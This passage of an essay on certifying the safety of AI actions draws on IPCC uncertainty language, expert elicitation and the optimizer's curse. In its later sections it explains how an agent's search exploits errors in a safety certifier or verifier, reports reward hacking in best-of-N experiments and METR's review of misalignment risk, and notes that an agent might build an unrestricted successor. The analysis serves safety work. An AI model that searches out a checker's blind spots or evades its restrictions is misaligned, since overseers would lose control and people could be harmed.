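Likelihood phrases also cause problems when people combine them. *Combining probability forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2019) found that people usually average numerical forecasts but count verbal ones, so after several advisers call an event "likely", they tend to conclude that it is "very likely". If three verifiers with the same blind spot each called harm "very unlikely", an operator might conclude that it was nearly impossible.

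The IPCC's own authors often depart from the official ranges when they interpret likelihood terms. For *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022), Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked them what range of probabilities combinations of likelihood and confidence terms conveyed. For "likely" with high confidence, half of the answers fell within the official range, and for "very unlikely" with high confidence, 42% did. With medium confidence, the shares were 18% and 20%.

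Some of these departures are reasonable. When confidence was medium, authors chose wider ranges closer to 50%, as if doubt about the evidence should make the estimate less extreme. The survey counted many such answers as inaccurate, but the guidance doesn't explain how to combine a probability of 0–10% with medium confidence in it.

Scott Janzwood's interviews with IPCC authors, cited by Kause and colleagues, suggest a cause. Some authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others took likelihood to be a model's output and confidence to be a judgement about that model. The difference is large for a certificate. If the two are interchangeable, "very unlikely" already allows for doubt about the model. If likelihood is only the model's output, "very unlikely" is the probability assuming the argument is sound, as in the equation of Ord and colleagues, and the reader still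 has to allow for that doubt. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) finds a related ambiguity in that IPCC probabilities are neither all frequencies nor all degrees of belief.

Janzwood also compared the chapters of three special reports with their summaries for policymakers. Low-confidence findings were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries. Authors explained that space was short and that governments wanted to hear what scientists knew. A certifier that passed only its most confident findings to the operators would likewise leave out a low-confidence warning about frost.

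The IPCC has made this kind of omission before, in its 2007 report, which left rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its sea-level projections but noted the exclusion. *Uncertainty* points out that a levee built for the middle of the projected range is very different from one built for the top.

Calibrated language can also become a bargaining tool. According to *Uncertainty*, Saudi Arabia's delegates slowed a 2021 meeting, held for governments to approve a summary line by line, by repeatedly questioning calibrated terms. A company that wanted a certificate, or a rival that wanted to block one, could dispute the grade of confidence in the same way.

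### Several bounds for one action

*Climate Change Assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) proposes a way to use the likelihood and confidence scales together. Assessors collect probability distributions for a quantity and sort them into tiers, from the most plausible to those that the evidence nearly rules out. The lowest level of confidence uses only the top tier, and each higher level adds the next one. At any level, assessors report the lowest and highest probabilities that the included distributions give the event.

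In their example about climate sensitivity, the top tier contains two distributions, one giving almost no chance of a sensitivity above 6 °C and the other just under 10%. If this tier represents medium confidence, authors can write that a sensitivity above 6 °C is "very unlikely (medium confidence)". High confidence adds three distributions, which can widen the range of probabilities but can't narrow it.

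This does not contradict the survey, in which authors gave wider ranges for medium confidence than for high. Those authors were comparing findings with stronger and weaker evidence, whereas Bradley and colleagues hold the evidence fixed and ask how precise a claim it will support.

A certifier could report its bounds in this form. Suppose the pipe at the plant has survived 1,000 openings in mild weather, and a brittle pipe would burst half the time in hard frost. The engineers choose which priors to allow at each level of confidence. The prior for brittleness applies to a pipe without corrosion.

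| Confidence | Prior for corrosion | Prior for brittleness | Bound on a mild day | Bound on a freezing night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 10% | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| High | up to 50% | up to 1% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| Very high | up to 90% | up to 20% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 |

On a mild day, the valve meets a limit of one in a million with high confidence but not with very high confidence. On a freezing night, the bound rises by a factor of more than 30,000 from the first row to the second, which shows the operators that the low figure depended on ignoring brittleness. Each row is an ambiguity set defined by a level of confidence instead of a radius.

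### Whether anyone can rank the distributions

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not carry out this proposal coherently. One practical difficulty is that hardly anyone has combined all the evidence into a posterior, even for climate sensitivity, which is much better understood than monsoon rainfall is. Most published distributions use only part of the evidence, such as data from ancient climates. None of these represents anybody's complete view, so it makes little sense to rank them as if they did.

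More fundamentally, there is no accepted principle for ranking complete posteriors by plausibility. Some may differ in their priors, others in whether they treat the lines of evidence as independent, and sorting them into tiers would require a way to compare these two kinds of difference. The paper also rejects the idea that higher confidence reflects more evidence, because every complete posterior uses the same evidence.

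Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* to a critique that recommends against adopting the proposal. They describe the proposal as an incremental way to systematise language the IPCC already uses, meant to make findings more consistent and confidence more useful in decisions.

A certifier avoids part of the objection. It can update every prior on the same data, so none of its distributions needs to omit half the evidence. It also doesn't always have to judge plausibility, because some assumptions are logically weaker than others. If the prior for corrosion is 10%, for example, then it is also at most 50%, so the second assumption deserves at least as much confidence as the first.

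But logic doesn't determine which assumption to relax. If the engineers had widened only the prior for corrosion, the bound on a freezing night would have been 4 in a million even at "very high" confidence, when the true probability was one in two. Logic also doesn't determine how wide a set must be to count as "high" confidence, so two teams could use the word differently. The objection is therefore right about the labels, but the table is still useful without them because operators can read the assumptions in each row and decide which they believe.

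Better procedures could make the labels more consistent. For evaluations of past climate policies, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* recommends basing confidence on systematic reviews of the evidence, so that others can repeat the assessment. This should work for harms with many past cases to review, but a new kind of AI action doesn't have them.

An AI certifier might also grade its own confidence. According to the IPCC briefing, AI cannot assign ratings of confidence or likelihood, partly because general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident. The briefing treats this as a limit inherent in how such systems work, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from tests of particular models. A better reason to have someone else do the grading is that a flaw in the certifier's world model would probably distort both the bound and the certifier's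 confidence in it.

### Weighting experts by their record

When nobody can measure a probability, organisations often ask experts to estimate it. In the earth sciences, according to a document from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the scales of time and space are usually too large to collect enough data to calculate a frequency. But experts disagree, and a simple average of their estimates gives overconfident experts as much weight as careful ones.

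Roger Cooke's "classical model" tests the experts first. Besides the real questions, they answer questions about their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With N questions, it comes from

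2N × D,

where D is the KL divergence of the observed shares in the four bins from the expected ones. For a calibrated expert and a large N, this quantity approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score rewards narrow ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cut-off.

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. The first has 1, 4, 4 and 1 true answers in the four bins, which gives an accuracy score of 0.83. The second has 3, 2, 2 and 3, which gives 0.002. The second expert's ranges missed the true answer on six of the ten questions, although each range should have had a 90% chance of including it. Even much narrower ranges would not give that expert a significant weight.

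In a 2019 study, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues applied this method to ice sheets with 22 specialists. For 5 °C of warming by 2100, the weighted estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise had a median of 51 cm and a 95th percentile of 178 cm. Including the other causes of sea-level rise raised the 95th percentile of the total above two metres. These estimates gave planners a high-end figure that included processes the models represented poorly.

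The method can't validate a probability of one in a million, because the test covers only the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Suppose two experts give the same three percentiles for every question, but one has a normal distribution in mind and the other a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The method gives them the same weight. If harm occurs when a quantity exceeds its median by four times as much as the 95th percentile does, the probability of harm is about 2 in 100 billion under the first expert's distribution and about 1 in 800 under the second's.

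The test questions are also about things that someone has already measured or soon will. An expert who knows how fast Greenland lost ice last year has shown some skill, but may still be wrong about the collapse of an ice sheet, which involves processes nobody has observed on that scale.

### Expert estimates of AI risk

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, put the chance at 0.38%. The two groups were about equally accurate on the questions that had come due by 2025, and accuracy had no clear relation to people's estimates of long-term risk. Weighting the forecasters by their record would therefore not have settled the disagreement.

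The wording of a question also affects the probabilities people give. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely such an outcome was to result from humans' inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, although this narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one.

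Conditional questions are more useful because people can check whether the condition has come true. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests indicated that a model had already done so by April 2025. If so, the experts' 1.5% estimate already applied.

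Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has suggested "confidence triplets" as a way to move beyond "p(doom)", a single probability of AI catastrophe. A format like this could distinguish someone who answers 50% after long study from someone who answers 50% because they have no idea. It would not make either estimate more accurate, and all the estimates above are thousands of times larger than one in a million. Such expert judgement can give a certifier a reason to block an action, but it can hardly support a certificate that the risk is below one in a million.

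### Deciding with imprecise bounds

Operators who receive several bounds still need a rule for choosing between them. Bradley and colleagues use a decision model by Brian Hill, in which higher stakes call for more confidence. If a burst at the plant would only wet the floor, the operators could rely on the high-confidence bound and open the valve on a mild day. If a burst would release poison gas, they should use the very-high-confidence bound, which keeps the valve shut. Bradley and others have since applied the approach to hurricane insurance, where companies usually take a weighted average of several models.

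Requiring more confidence for worse harms seems better than requiring the same confidence for every action, but it is difficult to apply to the worst harms. A catastrophe that ends civilisation requires the highest level of confidence, and the set of theories considered at that level may include some under which harm is almost certain. The certifier would then refuse nearly every action. Refusing can also be dangerous, for example when the action is opening a valve to relieve pressure in a tank, so operators should use the same set of theories to compare the worst cases of acting and refusing.

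Analysts can sometimes find a workable plan without knowing the probability of catastrophe. The IPCC uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. One method for such cases is robust decision making. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in many possible futures, search for the conditions that make it fail, then change the plan and test it again. Seven American states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation used this method to look for ways to manage the Colorado River's water.

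At the plant, the plan "open the valve whenever the certifier approves" fails if the steel is brittle and the night is freezing. Adding "but never in frost" prevents that failure but causes some delay. The engineers don't have to agree on whether the chance of brittle steel is 1% or 20%. But the search can find only failures that its simulations can produce, so someone still has to include temperature in them.

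*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* contrasts methods designed for deep uncertainty with "predict-then-act" analysis, which seeks an agreed forecast and then recommends a policy. Critics say predict-then-act analysis encourages advisers to sound more certain than they are. A company that needs a certificate to sell a product has the same incentive.

Planners can also choose actions they can change later. A coastal town might decide now to build a higher wall once the sea has risen by 30 cm, and monitor the sea level until then. This works because the sea rises slowly. It is much less useful against a catastrophe that arrives without warning.

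The Sixth Assessment Report also includes what the 2007 report left out, but keeps it separate from the main sea-level projections. Those projections cover only processes that scientists understand with at least medium confidence, and give a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. The report covers low-confidence ice-sheet processes through storylines, which describe the physical events that would lead to a much higher sea level. It concludes that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 cannot be ruled out. The main range may be reasonable for designing a seaside park, but designers of a nuclear plant should consider the storylines.

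A certifier could add storylines to a certificate in the same way. One might read, "The steel may turn brittle in hard frost. If so, the pipe could burst half the time. Nobody has tested it in the cold." This gives no overall probability of a burst, but operators can learn from it when to keep the valve shut and which test to run. But someone can invent a storyline against any action, so a storyline should count only if it describes a mechanism consistent with what scientists know, and preferably one that somebody can test.

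### METR's review of a low-risk finding

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

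METR was also not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose an assessor begins with a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the methods never raise a false alarm. If they detect a high risk 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If they detect it only half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 5%.

On the IPCC's scales, METR's conclusion would probably rate as low probability with low or medium confidence. The 2010 rule would discourage authors from stating the probability, but METR's reasoning is useful even without a number. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not very capable, the finding may not hold for the next model.

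However, outsiders could not check all of the evidence. Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

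## When an agent selects the actions that pass the test

An AI agent that looks for the best action a certifier will approve is also searching for the certifier's errors, even if nobody intends it to. The atmosphere doesn't do this to climate models. If the certifier underestimates the danger of one action, the agent can still choose it after the certifier has blocked others that are just as dangerous. A certifier can therefore be accurate about most actions and still be wrong about the one the agent chooses.

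### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the option with the best estimate leads to disappointment on average, even when every estimate is unbiased (its errors average zero). Let V be the estimates and μ the true values. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is really best. Then

V(i) − μ(i) ≥ V(i) − μ(j) ≥ V(j) − μ(j).

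The first step holds because j is actually the best, and the second holds because i has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages at least zero.

With three equally good options and independent normal errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the errors. It rises to 1.54 with ten options and about 3.85 with 10,000. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) found a mistake in their original simulation. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the correction raised the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54.

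The same thing happens with estimates of risk. Suppose 10,000 actions each have a true 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, and the certifier's estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction (a standard deviation of half a power of ten). The chance that a given action's estimate falls below 1 in a million is only 3 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one of the 10,000 estimates does is 27%.

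As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose "disciplined skepticism", which means combining each estimate with a prior. If the true risks of actions vary around 10⁻⁴ as widely as the estimates vary around the truth, we should move an estimate of 10⁻⁶ halfway back toward 10⁻⁴ on a log scale, to 10⁻⁵. With the right prior, this removes the average disappointment. But Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, and there is no good answer for a new kind of action.

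### Ten thousand candidate actions

An agent usually seeks the action with the highest reward rather than the one with the lowest estimated risk, which can make the effect much stronger. Suppose an agent has 10,000 candidate actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The certifier passes every safe action and passes each dangerous one with probability 0.001. On average, 0.1 dangerous actions pass along with 9,900 safe ones, so an action drawn at random from those that pass has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous.

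If the dangerous actions have the highest reward, the agent picks one whenever at least one passes the test. This happens with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. The certifier is as accurate as before, but the way the agent chooses makes harm nearly 10,000 times more likely. To reduce the risk to one in a million, the certifier would have to pass each dangerous action with a probability of at most one in 100 million.

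Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove a general version. If each of N independently drawn candidates has a probability ε of being both dangerous and approved, and such actions pay best, the agent picks one with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

In the example, ε is one in 100,000, so a search of 300,000 candidates would raise the probability of a dangerous choice to 95%. A large enough search makes such a choice nearly certain, however small ε is.

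The 10% figure assumes that the certifier's errors are independent, that the agent searches every candidate, and that dangerous actions earn more reward than safe ones. The table shows the effect of changing one thing in the example.

| Change to the example | Chance of a dangerous choice |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The agent examines only 100 random candidates | 0.1% |
| Pay is unrelated to danger | 0.001% |
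| The certifier passes all the dangerous actions or none | 0.1% |
| The agent chooses ten times, with new candidates each time | 63% |

The fourth row describes a certifier whose errors all come from one gap in its world model. Shared errors make a dangerous choice less likely here, as they reduce the average disappointment in Smith and Winkler's setting. But if the gap exists and nobody repairs it, the agent will choose a dangerous action every time. A probability as low as 0.001 is also hard to justify for a gap such as the missing theory about frost.

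### Which errors a search can exploit

Wachi and colleagues tested their theory on language models by generating 256 responses to each of 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests. They removed some responses with a safety filter, then chose the remaining response that a reward model scored highest for quality. A separate classifier judged whether the chosen response was safe. With one reward model, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with a single response to 13.4% with 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%, although the responses and the filter were the same. A larger search is therefore dangerous only if unsafe options tend to get the highest scores.

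An experiment with a simulated robot arm is closer to the certifier's case, because the verifier was a world model. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to predict the results of candidate movements, then added errors to it. With an accurate simulator, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 cut the share of episodes with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty simulators, the share fell only to 9.1%.

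The search still helped slightly on average, but it also selected more movements for which the simulator's predictions were wrong. In one test, the robot could choose only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. The number of decisions that actually broke a safety rule rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. A filter that relied on the same predictions could not have caught these violations.

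If an evaluation's error has a known limit that holds for every option, the loss from searching for the best-rated option is also limited. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if an evaluation is never off by more than ε, the option it rates highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however many options there are. If a certifier never understates a risk by more than ε, every action it passes has a true risk of at most the permitted level plus ε. An error that is small only on tested examples doesn't give this protection, because the agent may choose options very unlike those examples.

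If the credible set contains the true theory, the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues holds for every action at once, so an agent cannot find an exception by searching. But a neural network would only approximate the bound, and they list as an open problem how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

The direction of the errors also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that training against a verifier that is too lenient leads an AI towards bad behaviour, while training against one that is too strict mostly wastes good options. Lenient errors did an estimated 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones in one implementation and 3.2 times as much in another. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they support using world models that exaggerate danger.

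### Other differences from climate science

Conservation laws limit how wrong a climate model can be. Energy that enters the atmosphere must either stay there or leave, so a modeller can check the model's energy budget even for a climate that nobody has seen. Similar laws apply to a pipe, but no such law determines what people will do with a new molecule or a piece of software.

The world can also change in response to a certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that has driven a million miles safely. That record may stop being a good guide if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. At the chemical plant, a certificate of one in a million might persuade the operators to inspect the pipe less often, which would make the certificate false. People respond to climate projections too, but climate scientists can treat emissions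 as a separate scenario. A certifier could similarly state the conditions under which its bound holds, such as monthly inspections.

A third difference is that an agent can invent new kinds of action. The climate of 2100 lies outside the historical record, but the physics will be the same. By contrast, a new action by an AI may cause harm through a process that appears nowhere in the data. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that conditions will shift, since powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. An agent that searches for unusually good results will also tend to choose unusual actions, which the certifier knows least about.

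### Limiting the search

Developers have one advantage over climate scientists, which is that they can change how the agent chooses. Wachi and colleagues prove a bound on how much a restricted choice can raise the risk. Let κ be the chance that an approved action is dangerous when the agent doesn't favour any of them, and let C measure how strongly its final choice favours some over others (C is 1 if it has no preference). The chance of a dangerous choice is then at most

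κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)).

This is the worst-case formula for a chi-square set with radius C − 1. Developers can set this radius, unlike the one around a world model, because they control how the agent chooses actions. In the 10,000-action example, κ is about one in 100,000, so setting C to 2 gives a limit of about 0.3%.

Directly capping the number of actions the agent searches gives a better limit on the risk. If the agent draws ten approved actions at random and takes the best, the chance of a dangerous choice is at most ten times κ, or about one in 10,000. However, a smaller search finds a worse action on average. If the payoff is normally distributed, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.85 for the best of 10,000.

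The cap must also cover the actions an agent considers while planning, since it may consider thousands before submitting one. The theory of Wachi and colleagues covers only independent candidates. They suggest that a search that learns from earlier scores could amplify errors more.

Limiting the search cannot reduce the risk below the average for approved actions. In the example, an approved action chosen at random already has a risk ten times higher than one in a million. Limiting the search can even increase the risk. With the second reward model, Wachi and colleagues' restricted method chose unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the full search.

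Khattar and colleagues tried a softer rule, under which the robot chose at random among the candidates but favoured those with high scores. For one kind of simulator error, this cut the share of episodes with violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. No single setting worked best for every kind of error. Limiting the search takes little effort and is usually worth doing, but it can't replace an accurate certifier.

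### Bounding the risk of the whole procedure

A certificate could instead cover the whole procedure, including the agent's choice. The most direct check is to test the agent and certifier together. In the example, if the agent chose the action in each of 50 independent trials, there would be a 99% chance of at least one dangerous action. If testers drew 50 approved actions at random, the chance would be only 0.05%. Trials that risk a catastrophe would have to be run in a simulator, which might have the same gaps as the certifier.

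Statisticians can also correct an estimate for selection. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, construct confidence intervals that remain valid for the option that looked best. A simpler, more cautious method makes the margins wide enough to cover every candidate at once. If the certifier's errors are normal and typically a factor of three, the 95% upper limit is about 7 times the estimate for one action and about 160 times the estimate for all 10,000 actions together.

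A margin of a factor of 160 might be tolerable, but the margin needed depends on the tail of the errors. If they follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, it grows to about 10¹⁷. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar pattern in optimisation more generally. As the tail of the error in a measure gets heavier relative to that of the real goal, pursuing the measure harder stops helping and can eventually do harm.

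*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) uses the record of a policy already known to be safe to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. Because the probability of each action is known under both policies, the method can reweight the old record to estimate the new policy's risk. Picking the policy that departs furthest while still looking safe would bring back the optimizer's curse. The method therefore caps how much more probable any action can become than it was under the safe policy. It starts with a low cap, raises it gradually, and stops before the estimated risk, with an added margin, exceeds the limit. Under some technical conditions, the guarantee covers the selected policy.

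The method suits moderate risks, such as false claims in medical answers, one of the cases it was tested on. As with conformal prediction, a limit of one in a million would require about a million harmless observations. The method also assumes that the world responds to each action as it did before. If the safe policy never takes some action, any finite cap keeps that action's probability at zero, so the method cannot approve a new kind of action.

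### Monitoring and safe modes

Even a valid certificate can become false later, so operators should watch for signs that the world model is failing. They could compare it with an alternative theory and raise an alarm when the alternative assigns the data observed so far 1,000 times the probability that the model does. If the model is correct, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to one in 1,000, however long the monitoring lasts.

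This would work well in the Student t example. If the alternative is the true distribution, each reading adds about 0.19 nats of evidence for it, so the alarm goes off after about 36 readings on average. The chance that harm occurs within that many readings is about 7%. At the chemical plant, the same monitor would detect nothing in mild weather, and the first sign of brittle steel might be the burst. A better alarm for that case would go off whenever the temperature falls below the lowest on record, which requires no theory about steel.

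The actions an agent selects tend to turn out worse than predicted, and this gap can serve as a warning sign. Operators should compare predictions with outcomes separately for the selected actions, because thousands of accurate predictions about other actions could hide the gap. This check is useful for harms that begin with small failures, but it comes too late if the first failure is a catastrophe.

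An alarm also needs a safe response. A DNA synthesiser can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its designers have to prepare a safe mode in advance, preferably one that uses only actions with a long record, and certify it separately.

### Deferring to a mentor

Another response is to hand the decision to a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can act in the agent's place. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps its most probable theories, adding them in order until they cover a fraction β of the total posterior probability. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case value across these theories. It asks the mentor to act when the mentor seems likely to do considerably better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

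They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened and that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent ever causes the event before the mentor does is at most

(1 − β) / (c × P(true theory)),

where P(true theory) is the prior of the truth and c is a constant that depends on the event.

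The proof uses a copy of the true theory that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No data can separate the two theories before the event, so the copy's posterior stays at c times the true theory's. The true theory's posterior is unlikely to fall far, for the same reason as in the harm bound, so the copy very probably stays among the plausible theories if β is close enough to one. While it does, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor.

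The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it. The theorem also holds however hard the agent searches, because the agent uses the same pessimistic beliefs to choose its plans and has no separate test to pass. But the guarantee doesn't apply if the true theory has a prior of zero, and even a positive prior can require extreme caution. With a prior of 0.1 and a c of one in a million, limiting the failure probability to one in a million requires the plausible theories to cover all but 10⁻¹³ of the posterior. With a prior of 10⁻³⁰, the figure is 10⁻⁴². Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent assigns the true theory a higher probability before it starts acting.

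*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar result with a simpler design. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below. If L is a million, a two-in-a-million chance of a permanent −L is enough to bring in the mentor. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so the agent can learn from them. The paper proves that the agent comes to match or beat its best mentor almost all the time.

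The safety result is that the agent will never cause an event before a mentor does if

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the required L. A larger L may also mean more interruptions. The expected number of steps on which low expected value triggers a mentor is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1 / P(true theory)),

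where γ sets how much the agent values future rewards. With L at a million, γ at 0.99 and a prior of 10⁻³⁰, this limit is about 7 billion steps.

The limit on interruptions and the performance result both require the prior to give the true environment a probability above zero, but the proof of safety does not. That proof relies on a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment, including those in which disaster follows a simple new event. If the prior left out the true environment, the agent might keep calling its mentors and never become useful, but it still wouldn't be the first to cause a simple new event.

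Nobody can compute that universal prior, and Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with very simple sets of theories. A neural network could approximate either design, but a search could then exploit the network's errors. Both designs also treat good and bad novelty alike, so the agent cannot be the first to achieve something if that achievement would be a simple new event. Ebtekar and Cohen add that an agent might build a successor without these restrictions.

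Both guarantees also depend on the mentor being safe. If nobody has ever opened the valve in frost, either agent would very probably leave that decision to the mentor. A mentor who knows about brittle steel will keep it shut, but one who doesn't may open it, in which case the pipe will burst half the time.
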